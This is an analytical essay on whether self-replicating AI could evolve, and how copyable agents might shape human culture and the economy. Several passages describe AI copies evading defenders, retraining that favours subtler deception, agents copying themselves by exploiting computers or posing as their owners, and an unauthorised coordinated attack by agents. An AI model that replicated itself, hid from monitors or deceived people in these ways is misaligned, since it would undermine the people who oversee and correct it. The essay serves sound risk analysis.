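In a laboratory, one breeder does the selecting, but once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can copy and change it for their own purposes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", in a passage that Boudry quotes. They add that selection happens in stages. A developer may favour docile models, but the platforms that later use them may favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters, and adversaries may favour skill at attacking.

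Boudry replies that selection by many separate people still counts as breeding. Medieval farmers had no central plan for their crops, and thousands of separate choices produced the dog breeds. He even finds the variety of breeders reassuring, since people with different tastes are unlikely to push all AI systems towards the same selfish type. If criminals breed harmful agents, he argues, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions, just as the harm of cigarettes comes from companies that design them to be addictive.

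He is right that this isn't blind selection in the sense that applies to rats. But the point about stages still holds, because an agent's success rates at each stage multiply. Suppose developers release a manipulative model only a quarter as often as an honest one, but users then copy it five times as often. The manipulative model ends up with $0.25 \times 5 = 1.25$ times as many copies, so the developers' efforts fail even though people make every choice.

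Charles Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for the case in between, where people kept the animals they liked best without meaning to change the breed. The awakened personas of 2025 fit this description well. Their users shared the prompts deliberately, but hardly any can have wanted to produce a population of personas that were likely to be shared.

It is more useful to ask whether anyone can stop a variant that turns out badly than to ask how many breeders there are. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from its chat service because it controlled the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. Open-weight models are still domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test, since people make the copies, but they are much harder to contain.

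### Containment that selects for evasion

Müller and his co-authors also warn that after an escape, any imperfect control over the reproduction of AI systems will select most strongly for traits that help them escape that control, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply.

In the earlier example, evaders declined because defenders removed them and left the other agents alone. Real defenders are more likely to remove copies that don't hide, because those are easier to find. Suppose a network contains 900 ordinary copies and 100 evaders, and that each would leave 1.2 offspring if nobody interfered. Defenders remove 20% of the ordinary copies each generation but only 5% of the evaders. Ordinary copies then leave $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$ offspring each, and evaders leave $1.2 \times 0.95 = 1.14$.

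The total falls from 1,000 to about 924 in the first six generations, then rises to nearly 1,080 by the thirteenth, when more than half of the copies are evaders. Defenders who stopped at that point and counted only the copies they could see might have thought they had succeeded.

The example also shows that control doesn't need to be perfect. Any kind of copy declines if defenders remove more than about 17% of it in each generation, because $1.2 \times 0.83$ is just under 1. But defenders have to do this even to the best evaders, including those that appear later. Using several unrelated measures would help. If one variant in a thousand gets past each of three measures, and the chances are independent, only one in a billion gets past all three. Doctors give several HIV drugs at once for the same reason. The chances wouldn't be independent if an agent could escape all three measures at once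 by finding a forgotten machine where none of them applied.

Boudry accepts that selection for evasion is a real danger, and he thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of the same essay, he notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Defenders would have docile AI systems of their own to hunt the feral ones. He thinks humanity would be in danger only if a feral system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

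The record of computer viruses is encouraging, but ordinary viruses depend on people to invent new methods of attack, which gives defenders time to respond. An arms race against agents that could invent their own methods might still end in a standoff, though probably a more expensive one.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary, which PNAS published in July 2026 together with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). In their reply, the three researchers appeal to the precautionary principle, by which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should plan for the worst that experts consider possible. They do not discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine or the question of many breeders.

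Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that caution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power kept coal plants running, and several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although the disease itself caused far more. He allows for a narrower principle of caution against catastrophes, but doubts that machine-learning experts are the right people to judge whether an AI system would want to dominate anyone. Two of the original paper's three authors were evolutionary biologists, so this doubt applies more to others in the debate.

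The best argument in the reply concerns testing. It repeats a point from *Evolvable AI* that draws on Hendrycks. Müller and colleagues point out that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, so rare failures may escape notice. If a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, the chance that 1,000 tests reveal nothing is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 90\%.$$

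Testers would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. A million copies each doing one such task a day would fail about a hundred times a day.

Boudry answers that breeders have always selected by behaviour and appearance, without understanding what went on inside the animals. That is true, but a faulty model can be running on a million machines before anyone discovers the fault, while a badly bred dog can bite only the people near it.

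They also disagree about deception. The reply warns that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and use it to replicate. Boudry says that biologists speak of deception when it serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction, neither of which is at stake for a language model. If a model lies, it is imitating the liars in its training data, and companies retrain models they catch lying, so selection currently works against deception.

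Retraining works at least against the deception that companies catch. If they catch 80% of crude lies but only 10% of subtle ones, retraining will favour subtlety, for the same reason that the defenders' efforts favoured evaders. How much this happens in practice is unknown. It would take many rounds in which the subtler variants kept an advantage, and Boudry is right that nobody has documented such a process.

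Müller and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence about how close the danger is: self-replication without explicit prompting, and "unauthorized self-copying" by agents that exploit weaknesses in computers. The second refers to the Palisade study, which is good evidence that agents can copy themselves but no evidence that they are inclined to, since they were following instructions. Müller and colleagues say that these abilities are not yet a consequence of evolution and argue only that the abilities would allow a transition to an ecosystem.

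The last disagreement is about a comparison in *Evolvable AI*, which asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI systems have never lived in the wild. The researchers answered that their point was that the ways a new disease could reach people were known in advance and regulators could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anybody knew them all.

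By the end, the two sides were closer on policy than on theory. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, which is also what the three researchers most want.

### Proposals to control reproduction

*Evolvable AI* proposes intervening in each of the three conditions for evolution. According to The Brighter Side of News, people would have to approve any step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself, which would limit replication. Developers would treat model variants as genetic material, recording and reviewing the origins of fine-tuned parts and merged models. Routine tests would penalise deception so that selection worked against it. The statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further and calls for central human control of reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

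Central control of that kind seems unattainable for models that are already public. An approval rule works where an agent has to ask, such as when it rents a server, but not on a machine it has broken into. Even when renting, an agent can pass as its owner by using the owner's login. The rule could still be worth having, because it would force agents to rely on theft, which is riskier and leaves fewer machines to choose from.

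Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but too vague for regulators. They want an assessment of whether a system, including the software around the model, could become a lineage. It would cover five properties:

- **Replication.** The system can start new instances by itself.
- **Persistence.** Prompts, memories, tools or other parts carry over to later instances.
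- **Variation.** The system can change these parts, for instance by rewriting or fine-tuning.
- **Selection.** Rewards, user engagement, sales or survival make some variants more common.
- **Access.** The system can use browsers, command lines, rented computers or robots.

Their example of why this is urgent is Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, memory, skills and helper agents during a single uninterrupted run. They would require developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of all such parts. Developers could release these agents only under firm limits, including a ban on renting computers without a person involved, a ban on unsupervised deployment, and a requirement that variants be signed and that the developer be able to revoke them. Developers would also have to show that shutdown still works when conditions change.

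The assessment has the right focus, since a very capable model that can't persist or reproduce won't evolve, while a weaker one that can do both might. But an ordinary coding assistant could have all five properties, because it may start helper agents, keep notes, edit them, compete for users and run commands. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their limits are mostly prohibitions, and they don't say how much of each property is too much.

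Records of descent have gaps as well. Developers on Hugging Face already fail to record many of their models' parents. A record of files would also miss subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits by training on its output, unless the record covered training data. And anyone can paste a persona into a new file that has no recorded parent. Signatures are more robust, but they work only on machines that check them, and a hijacked TV box won't check them.

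One natural measure for a numerical threshold is $R$, the number of working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. Testers could put an agent in a sealed network, count its copies and the copies those make, and refuse to release it if $R$ might exceed 1. Showing that $R$ is below 1 would be hard. If an agent failed in all 60 attempts to copy itself, its true success rate could still be about 5%, and at that rate a copy that made 20 attempts would make one working copy on average. The result would also hold only for the harness that the testers used, and someone who downloaded the model could give it a better one.

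## How unfamiliar reasoning enters human society

AI systems that have never copied themselves have already changed how people play board games, do mathematics and talk. These cases are the best guide to what a self-replicating population might add, though they differ in what was unfamiliar about the machine's reasoning. Tests that count an agent's copies don't measure which ideas the copies carry or which of those ideas people would adopt.

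Sometimes only the conclusion is surprising. For example, a chess program proposes an odd move, and a grandmaster looks at what follows and agrees that it works. In other cases the result is correct but people can't follow the steps that led to it, as with a proof that a computer has checked but no mathematician has understood. Some reasoning also serves aims or relies on categories that people don't share. A hypothetical agent might sort everyone it deals with by how many more copies of itself they could support.

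Reasoning can be opaque or foreign without being both. A proof that nobody understands may still answer a question people asked, and anyone could follow the imaginary agent's sorting after a short explanation, even though it is foreign. Fears about alien minds are mostly about foreign reasoning, but nearly all of the evidence concerns reasoning that is surprising or opaque.

### The space of possible minds

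In a 1984 paper, the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed a systematic study of what he called the space of possible minds. He wanted it to draw on research into animals and computers as well as people (Ball, *The Book of Minds*, 2022). According to Mind Matters' *AI expert* (2022), Sloman wanted to abandon the idea of one major boundary between things with minds and things without. He pictured many sorts of mind with gaps between them (Yampolskiy, *The Universe of Minds*, 2014). In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

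Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, uses the same idea to argue that AI could be very strange. His diagram on Read the Sequences shows all human minds as a tiny dot inside a far larger space of possible minds. This is a useful warning against assuming that anything intelligent must think as people do. But the diagram gives no probabilities, and engineers don't pick designs at random, so the size of the space is weak evidence about what they will build.

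The historian Yuval Noah Harari has suggested that AI should stand for "alien intelligence", because these systems make decisions and create ideas differently from people. The usual reply is that language models learn from text that people wrote, so they reason in human terms. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans hold a related view. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises it as the claim that large models are a cultural technology, closer to markets or the printing press than to intelligent agents. On this view, the models reorganise what people have produced and lose some of it in the process.

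The reply works better for what models know than for how they reach their answers. Text records what people concluded and some of their reasons, and a model might learn to reproduce both by a process quite unlike a person's. Later training can also move a model away from the human record if it rewards success rather than imitation. The best-known example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. The move came from games the program had played against itself, so "alien" seems a fairer word for AlphaGo than for a chatbot.

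### What players learned from Go and chess programs

AlphaGo won the match, and other superhuman Go programs followed by 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined how professionals played before and after. They took more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they had KataGo, another superhuman program, choose its own move in the same position, and they scored the player's move as

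$$Q = 100 - (W_{\text{AI}} - W_{\text{human}}),$$

where $W$ is KataGo's estimate, in per cent, of the chance of winning after each move. If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the score is 97.

The scores had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game. This move should come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016 it began to come earlier. These new moves had been about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. After 2016 they were less than 0.1 points worse, because they had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6.

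The players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent, yet play between moves 21 and 50 still improved. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line also got better. The increase in novelty remained when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, as if they predated the change.

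These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't establish that trying new moves caused the improvement, as Shin and colleagues acknowledge. KataGo may also slightly overrate players who trained with similar programs and came to favour the same moves.

In chess, researchers deliberately tried to teach people a program's ideas. AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept the patterns that contained something absent from human games and helped another AI system choose better moves, then turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

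Each grandmaster first tried a set of puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The published percentages work out to 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 out of 52 afterwards. One player went from none of 12 to five, and another from six of 16 to seven. No comparison group tried both sets without seeing the solutions, so the scores may have risen because the second set was easier. The players may also have learned to expect an odd answer.

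The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, provokes a pawn move and then retreats the bishop to the square where most players would have put it immediately. The grandmaster had chosen that square, but after seeing the solution explained how the pawn, once moved, would later become a target. A player called another plan "not natural".

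AlphaZero played to win, as did the grandmasters who studied its ideas, but it gave less weight to the value of its pieces and the safety of its king, and more to space and active pieces. Schut and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a program trained against itself plays as if its opponent will reply perfectly, whereas people often complicate a game in the hope that a human opponent will make a mistake. They also suggest that because the program doesn't get tired, it has no reason to finish quickly. This is a mild case of unfamiliar reasoning, and it may be why one grandmaster failed to learn an idea that put space and activity ahead of getting the king to safety.

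### When a machine's discovery lasts

Grandmasters are unusually good students. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann et al., 2025) tested whether ordinary people would keep a machine's discovery after the machine was gone. The 1,155 paid participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network whose links were worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links, but people tend to avoid losses.

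The researchers formed 30 populations of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had trained on 1,000 networks. Later participants saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

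Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. Nine of these 15 populations kept the strategy in every later generation, and the other six lost it. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of participants in the mixed populations could describe the strategy in writing, so many of them did more than copy moves.

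Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can change how people solve problems if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better. In their simulations, machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random instead of a high scorer. In a 2022 experiment, people imitated an AI system's superior but unintuitive solution, though later learners did not adopt it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*.

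Many machine discoveries don't meet the second condition. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes with superhuman accuracy, but biologists use its predictions without learning its way of reasoning or gaining a new intuition for how proteins fold.

### Proofs that nobody has followed

Many more results of this kind have recently appeared in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step of a proof follows from the ones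 before it. The check doesn't require anyone to understand the argument, so a mathematician can rely on a theorem without knowing why it is true.

At least one mathematician seems to be building on an AI proof that people may not understand. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had simplified his own work. He also said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. It had not yet been verified, so building on it was risky.

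A computer can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to make sure the statement means what the paper claims, so checking can't fully replace understanding. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, with a proof in Lean. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, but the computer never checked the argument that readers of the paper would study.

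Errors also spread through results that depend on each other. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the two related papers, and OpenAI revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Suppose that each unchecked result has a 5% chance of being wrong and that a new proof relies on 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is

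$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

It isn't clear how much of the opacity comes from the mathematics and how much from bad writing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one senior mathematician told a colleague that the paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited at least one write-up to make it more readable. Some of the others may also become clearer, and results that are opaque today could then turn out to be understandable, though still surprising.

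Reasoning developed with AI can still be familiar to people. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Researchers have reportedly verified the proof. According to 72news.ru, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called it largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created. She added that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as that it is.

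### Words that people pick up without noticing

Go players and mathematicians try to judge what a machine offers them, but people can also absorb things from a machine without judging them. The clearest measurements of this concern vocabulary. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers and 1,000 talks, and found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", were becoming more frequent in both.

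Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, because a chatbot may have written the script for scripted speech. They have since extended the study to 824,634 podcast episodes, up to April 2026. They compared each word that ChatGPT favoured with a combination of words it didn't favour that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more frequent than its comparison 13 to 18 months after the release (95% interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

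An experiment with 496 people showed that they can pick up a chatbot's wording without noticing. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

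Adopting a new word is not the same as adopting a new way of reasoning, and saying "delve" brings no benefit that would explain its spread. Yakura and colleagues ask whether associations and ways of thinking could spread in the same way, but they haven't tested this. In science podcasts, use of "delve" later fell to 15% below its comparison level, after people had begun to recognise it as a chatbot's word and newer OpenAI models had stopped overusing it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed common.

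### Machine culture and the variety of human thought

In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe all of these cases as parts of one development. They define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and argue that machines are changing each of the processes by which culture evolves. Machines generate new items, as AlphaGo did with Move 37. Chatbots transmit items from one person to another, often in altered form. Recommendation systems help select items by influencing which songs, posts and videos people see.

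People still do much of the selecting. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on changes in word meaning, treats machines as a source of variants among which people and institutions choose. People also select the machines, because human preferences shape how developers train a chatbot. The chatbot then talks to millions of people and may shift their preferences. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that this creates feedback loops between human and machine culture.

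Such a loop could easily make culture narrower. In a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas higher on average, but these stories were more similar to each other. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found in 2023 that people wrote less varied essays with a model trained to follow instructions, while help from a base model had no clear effect. Both experiments used short tasks and models that are now old, but their results are in the direction one would expect given how similar today's models are.

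A model can give people ideas they wouldn't have had and still reduce the variety among them. Suppose there are 20 possible ideas for a story and writers choose evenly among them, so two writers pick the same idea 5% of the time. Then 40% of the writers start using whatever idea a model suggests, and the model suggests one particular idea 80% of the time and chooses evenly among the other 19 the rest of the time. That idea's share rises from 5% to 35%, and the chance that two writers pick the same idea rises to about 14%. Yet most of those who asked the model got an idea they wouldn't have had, and all 20 ideas are still in use.

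The rise in novelty among Go players doesn't contradict this. Shin and colleagues compared each game with earlier games, so their measure would go up even if all professionals abandoned the old openings for the same few new ones. But unlike most chatbot users, Go players had programs that had learned from self-play instead of human examples and could estimate how good any move was, including one the player had invented.

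### What self-replication would add

It is possible to construct an argument that ideas from self-replicating agents would be worse than ideas from chatbots. The argument combines claims by different people with some inferences that nobody has tested:

1. Populations of agents have a culture that evolves.
2. An idea in such a population persists because it spreads, whether or not it is true or useful.
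3. Some of these ideas reach people and take hold.
4. No operator answers for them or can withdraw them.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that populations of LLM agents, which vary in their base models and instructions, satisfy the conditions for natural selection, and that agents in real use will undergo cultural evolution. In the paper's experiment, however, the agents played a game about giving, and the researchers' rules determined whose strategies the next generation saw. Agents on Moltbook, which had no such rules, often seemed to keep little of what they read. Cultural evolution is therefore most plausible for ideas that agents write into their memory files and pass to their copies.

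The second claim goes back to Dawkins's memes and Blackmore's third replicator, and it is true of some ideas but not others. Suppose that every agent with a certain true idea leads to 1.05 agents with that idea in the next generation, while a false but catchier idea manages 1.10. If the false idea starts with 1% of the total, it reaches half in about 99 generations. But if agents check what they hear and reject a share $c$ of the false idea's new copies, its figure falls to

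$$1.10\,(1-c),$$

which is below 1.05 as soon as $c$ exceeds about 4.5%. Even careless checking can favour the truth when the false idea is only slightly catchier.

The effect of selection on an idea therefore depends on whether anyone can check it. A wrong belief about how to install software stops an agent from making copies, so selection would quickly remove it. A computer can check a formal proof, and a Go player can see who wins. But there is no quick test for claims about an agent's inner life, what people owe it, or whom to trust. On these subjects, selection would favour whatever persuades people to keep the agent running, as it may have done with the awakened personas of 2025. Self-replicating agents would therefore probably be much less reliable about themselves than about servers. This is an inference, but it suggests that foreign reasoning is most likely to develop on these subjects,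 because ideas about them would succeed by spreading.

The third claim depends on how many people the agents can reach. The podcast study and the network game show that people adopt a machine's words and strategies, sometimes without knowing where they came from. When Yakura and colleagues simulated the spread of a word through a social network, one committed speaker had far more influence as a hub than in a random position. Company chatbots are hubs because they have hundreds of millions of users. A population of agents on hijacked TV boxes would have little computing power and resemble many minor speakers, unless its text went viral or got into the training data of a popular model.

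The fourth claim is also an inference, but a fairly strong one. In the existing cases, the operator made some of the corrections. OpenAI withdrew the faulty manuscripts, and its newer models stopped favouring "delve". Nobody could do the same for a population that had escaped its owners, and an agent that accepted outside corrections might leave fewer copies than one that ignored them. Still, people have always dealt with rumours and folk remedies that nobody is responsible for. They can ask for evidence and hold a newspaper or website responsible for what it repeats, although that becomes harder if the agents pass as people.

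Self-replication might also add very little variety at first. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a million of them could flood a discussion with essentially one opinion. Lineages would have to spend a long time in different niches, or redesign themselves in ways that don't come from their base models, before their reasoning differed much from a chatbot's.

If they did become different, people could benefit. Suppose an approach to a certain kind of problem succeeds 10% of the time. Ten agents that share it and always fail together also solve only 10% of such problems, but with ten independent approaches the chance that at least one succeeds is

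$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Varied agents would also be better at finding each other's mistakes, and people could learn some of what they discovered. In the network game, people in the mixed populations scored about 309 points more on average than people in the all-human ones. The difference was still 229 points in the last generation, long after the machines were gone.

A laboratory can get these benefits without self-replicating agents, while deciding which systems to run. It needs systems that have learned in different ways, problems where people can see which answer is better, and time to study the answers. AlphaZero's developers did this when they let it learn chess without human games and then asked grandmasters to interpret the result.

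## What long competition among copies would lead to

A laboratory can choose which systems it runs, but not which ones its competitors run. Several writers have tried to work out what would happen if minds that are easy to copy had to compete to earn a living over many generations. Most of them were writing about emulations (detailed computer simulations of particular human brains, also called uploads or ems). Much of their reasoning also applies to AI agents, because it depends on how easy copying is and hardly at all on how the copied mind works.

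### Wages when workers are easy to copy

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that people would learn to emulate brains before they could write software with human-level ability. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so that premise looks wrong, but his economic argument doesn't depend on it.

In his example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer asks whether a copy of her would find life worth living on a lawyer's wage. If so, she agrees to the copy. It can start work almost immediately because it already has her training, and it can borrow the money for its hardware. She reasons the same way about each further copy until the wage has fallen to the lowest income at which she thinks a copy is worth making. Most uploads may refuse to do this, but a few willing ones are enough to push wages down this far, provided there are too many of them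 to agree to keep wages up.

Suppose the hourly wage for lawyers is $40 minus one cent for every lawyer in the market. With 1,000 human lawyers it is $30, and they quit if it falls below $25. Running an upload costs $2 an hour, and one upload is willing to make copies as long as they earn at least $3. She will stop at 3,700 copies, when the wage is $3 and all the human lawyers have quit. If another upload with the same training would settle for $2.50, her copies will replace all of the first upload's. An AI agent that wants nothing for itself would accept a wage as low as the cost of its computing.

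The result changes a great deal if something limits copying. The table shows four cases with the same numbers.

| Who limits copying | Copies | Human lawyers | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3,700 | 1,000 leave | $3.00 |
| The only family of copies, to maximise its income | 1,850 | 1,000 leave | $21.50 |
| The law, with a cap of 500 copies | 500 | 1,000 stay | $25.00 |
| The law, with a tax of $22 an hour on each copy | 500 | 1,000 stay | $25.00 |

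Under the cap, each copy earns $22 more than the minimum she would accept. She keeps that money if she owns herself, but if a company owns the right to copy her, it can take most of it. Under the tax, the government collects $11,000 an hour, which is more than enough to compensate the human lawyers for the $5,000 an hour they have lost between them. Hanson prefers taxes to bans for this reason, though he notes in a footnote that, counted per copy, such a tax takes from the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also thinks total wealth would grow, so people who own enough shares and property would get richer without working, while those who have only their labour to sell would not.

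In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson developed the scenario into a whole society, whose economy might double every few weeks. Econlib (2016) accepts the technology for the sake of argument but still finds the book's reasoning insufficiently rigorous. The most serious difficulty in applying the scenario to AI is probably that companies own the leading models and can charge more than the computing costs, as the family of copies does in the table. But anyone can run an open-weight model, so wages should fall towards the cost of computing, at least for the work that such models can do.

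Falling wages would also change who the workers are. Hanson expects copies of the uploads willing to work for the lowest wages to make up most of the population, so their values would become the usual ones. Lenders would speed this up by looking for candidates who are likely to repay. He expects the winners to be lineages that invest well, in new copies, new skills or even leisure, and that give up any "frills" that don't pay for themselves. The most eager copiers wouldn't win, because a lineage that makes copies it can't afford ends up with less wealth and eventually fewer members. The winners would also worry less about death, and a copy that expects to be deleted might think of it as forgetting a party after drinking too much.

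### What competition could remove

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competition could eliminate activities that may be what makes life worth living. People spend time on humour, love, art, games and conversation for their own sake, and beings that do none of this could displace those that do if they are more productive. In one of his scenarios, the winners work all the time. In another, uploaded minds replace more and more of their mental functions with standard modules bought from specialists, until the economy is still productive but perhaps nobody in it is conscious.

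If competition lasts long enough, a small handicap can reduce a lineage to a tiny share of the wealth. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. One reinvests all its returns and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its returns on things it enjoys and grows by 9%. The second lineage's share of their combined wealth falls from half to 1% in about 500 years. In a faster economy, where the first lineage doubled its wealth every month and the second grew by 90% a month, the same decline would take seven and a half years.

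The second lineage in this example still gets richer every year even as its share shrinks, so Hanson tells people who don't want to be copied to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". To eliminate it, a case of competitive exclusion, the first lineage would have to compete for something in fixed supply, such as energy or land, and bid up the price until the other couldn't pay.

We also don't know which traits are useless. Hanson thinks that our taste for friendship, comfort and adventure helped our ancestors to multiply, and some of it might still help. A population that never played might discover less. But Bostrom's argument requires only that some traits we would be sorry to lose are handicaps.

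Bostrom sees only one reliable remedy, a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government or a much worse regime. A smaller power would not be enough, because a country that protected its citizens' leisure would be outgrown by one that didn't. But a power able to stop evolution everywhere could also impose bad values everywhere, and no competitor would be left to correct it.

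### Copies that act as one

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that competition among emulations could produce very large cooperating groups. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for its aims. Members might accept deletion because they regard any copy as a continuation of themselves, or because they care more about a cause than about their own survival.

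This willingness makes a group more productive. The group can save the state of a worker when she is sharpest, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It can also teach a thousand copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. A self-interested worker would try to escape both procedures. Where wages barely cover the cost of computing, even a small advantage lets a superorganism outbid everyone else for hardware. A superorganism can also limit its own numbers without a court to enforce its copyright, so it would earn the higher wage in the table's second row.

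Shulman thinks the difference would be even larger in war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would only have to replace the lost copies, which would take less than seven weeks if its population doubled every two weeks.

Hamilton's rule implies that selection favours cooperation among exact copies, because whatever makes one copy help is also present in the copy it helps. A parent copy that values two of its descendants equally also has reason to encourage each to value the other as much as itself. In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents coordinated during an unauthorised attack, although the company had started those copies, not the agents themselves.

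Identical copies can still have conflicting aims. Two agents with the same weights and the instruction "make as much money as you can for your owner" are rivals if they have different owners. So are two copies that each want to stay running on the last available chip. One reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that copies gain little from sharing the belief that the individual comes first.

Copies also change after copying. Suppose each member of a group would leave one offspring on its own, but gives up 0.1 offspring to help others and gains 0.3 from their help, so it leaves 1.2. A copy whose memory file has changed so that it takes help without giving any leaves 1.3. If its descendants inherit the change, they grow from one in a million to half of the group in about 170 generations. Cancers arise in a similar way among the nearly identical cells of an animal's body.

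Shulman proposes regularly replacing each copy, before its values can drift, with a fresh one from the same saved state. This would stop the cheats in the example, but it would also discard what the copies have learned. Suppose a fresh copy runs for an hour, spending the first ten minutes reading about its task and the rest working at 1.5 times the normal rate. It achieves 1.25 times as much in that hour as an ordinary worker. If the reading takes half an hour, it achieves only 0.75 times as much. Shulman suggests saving a new state after the reading, but this helps only if several tasks need the same preparation.

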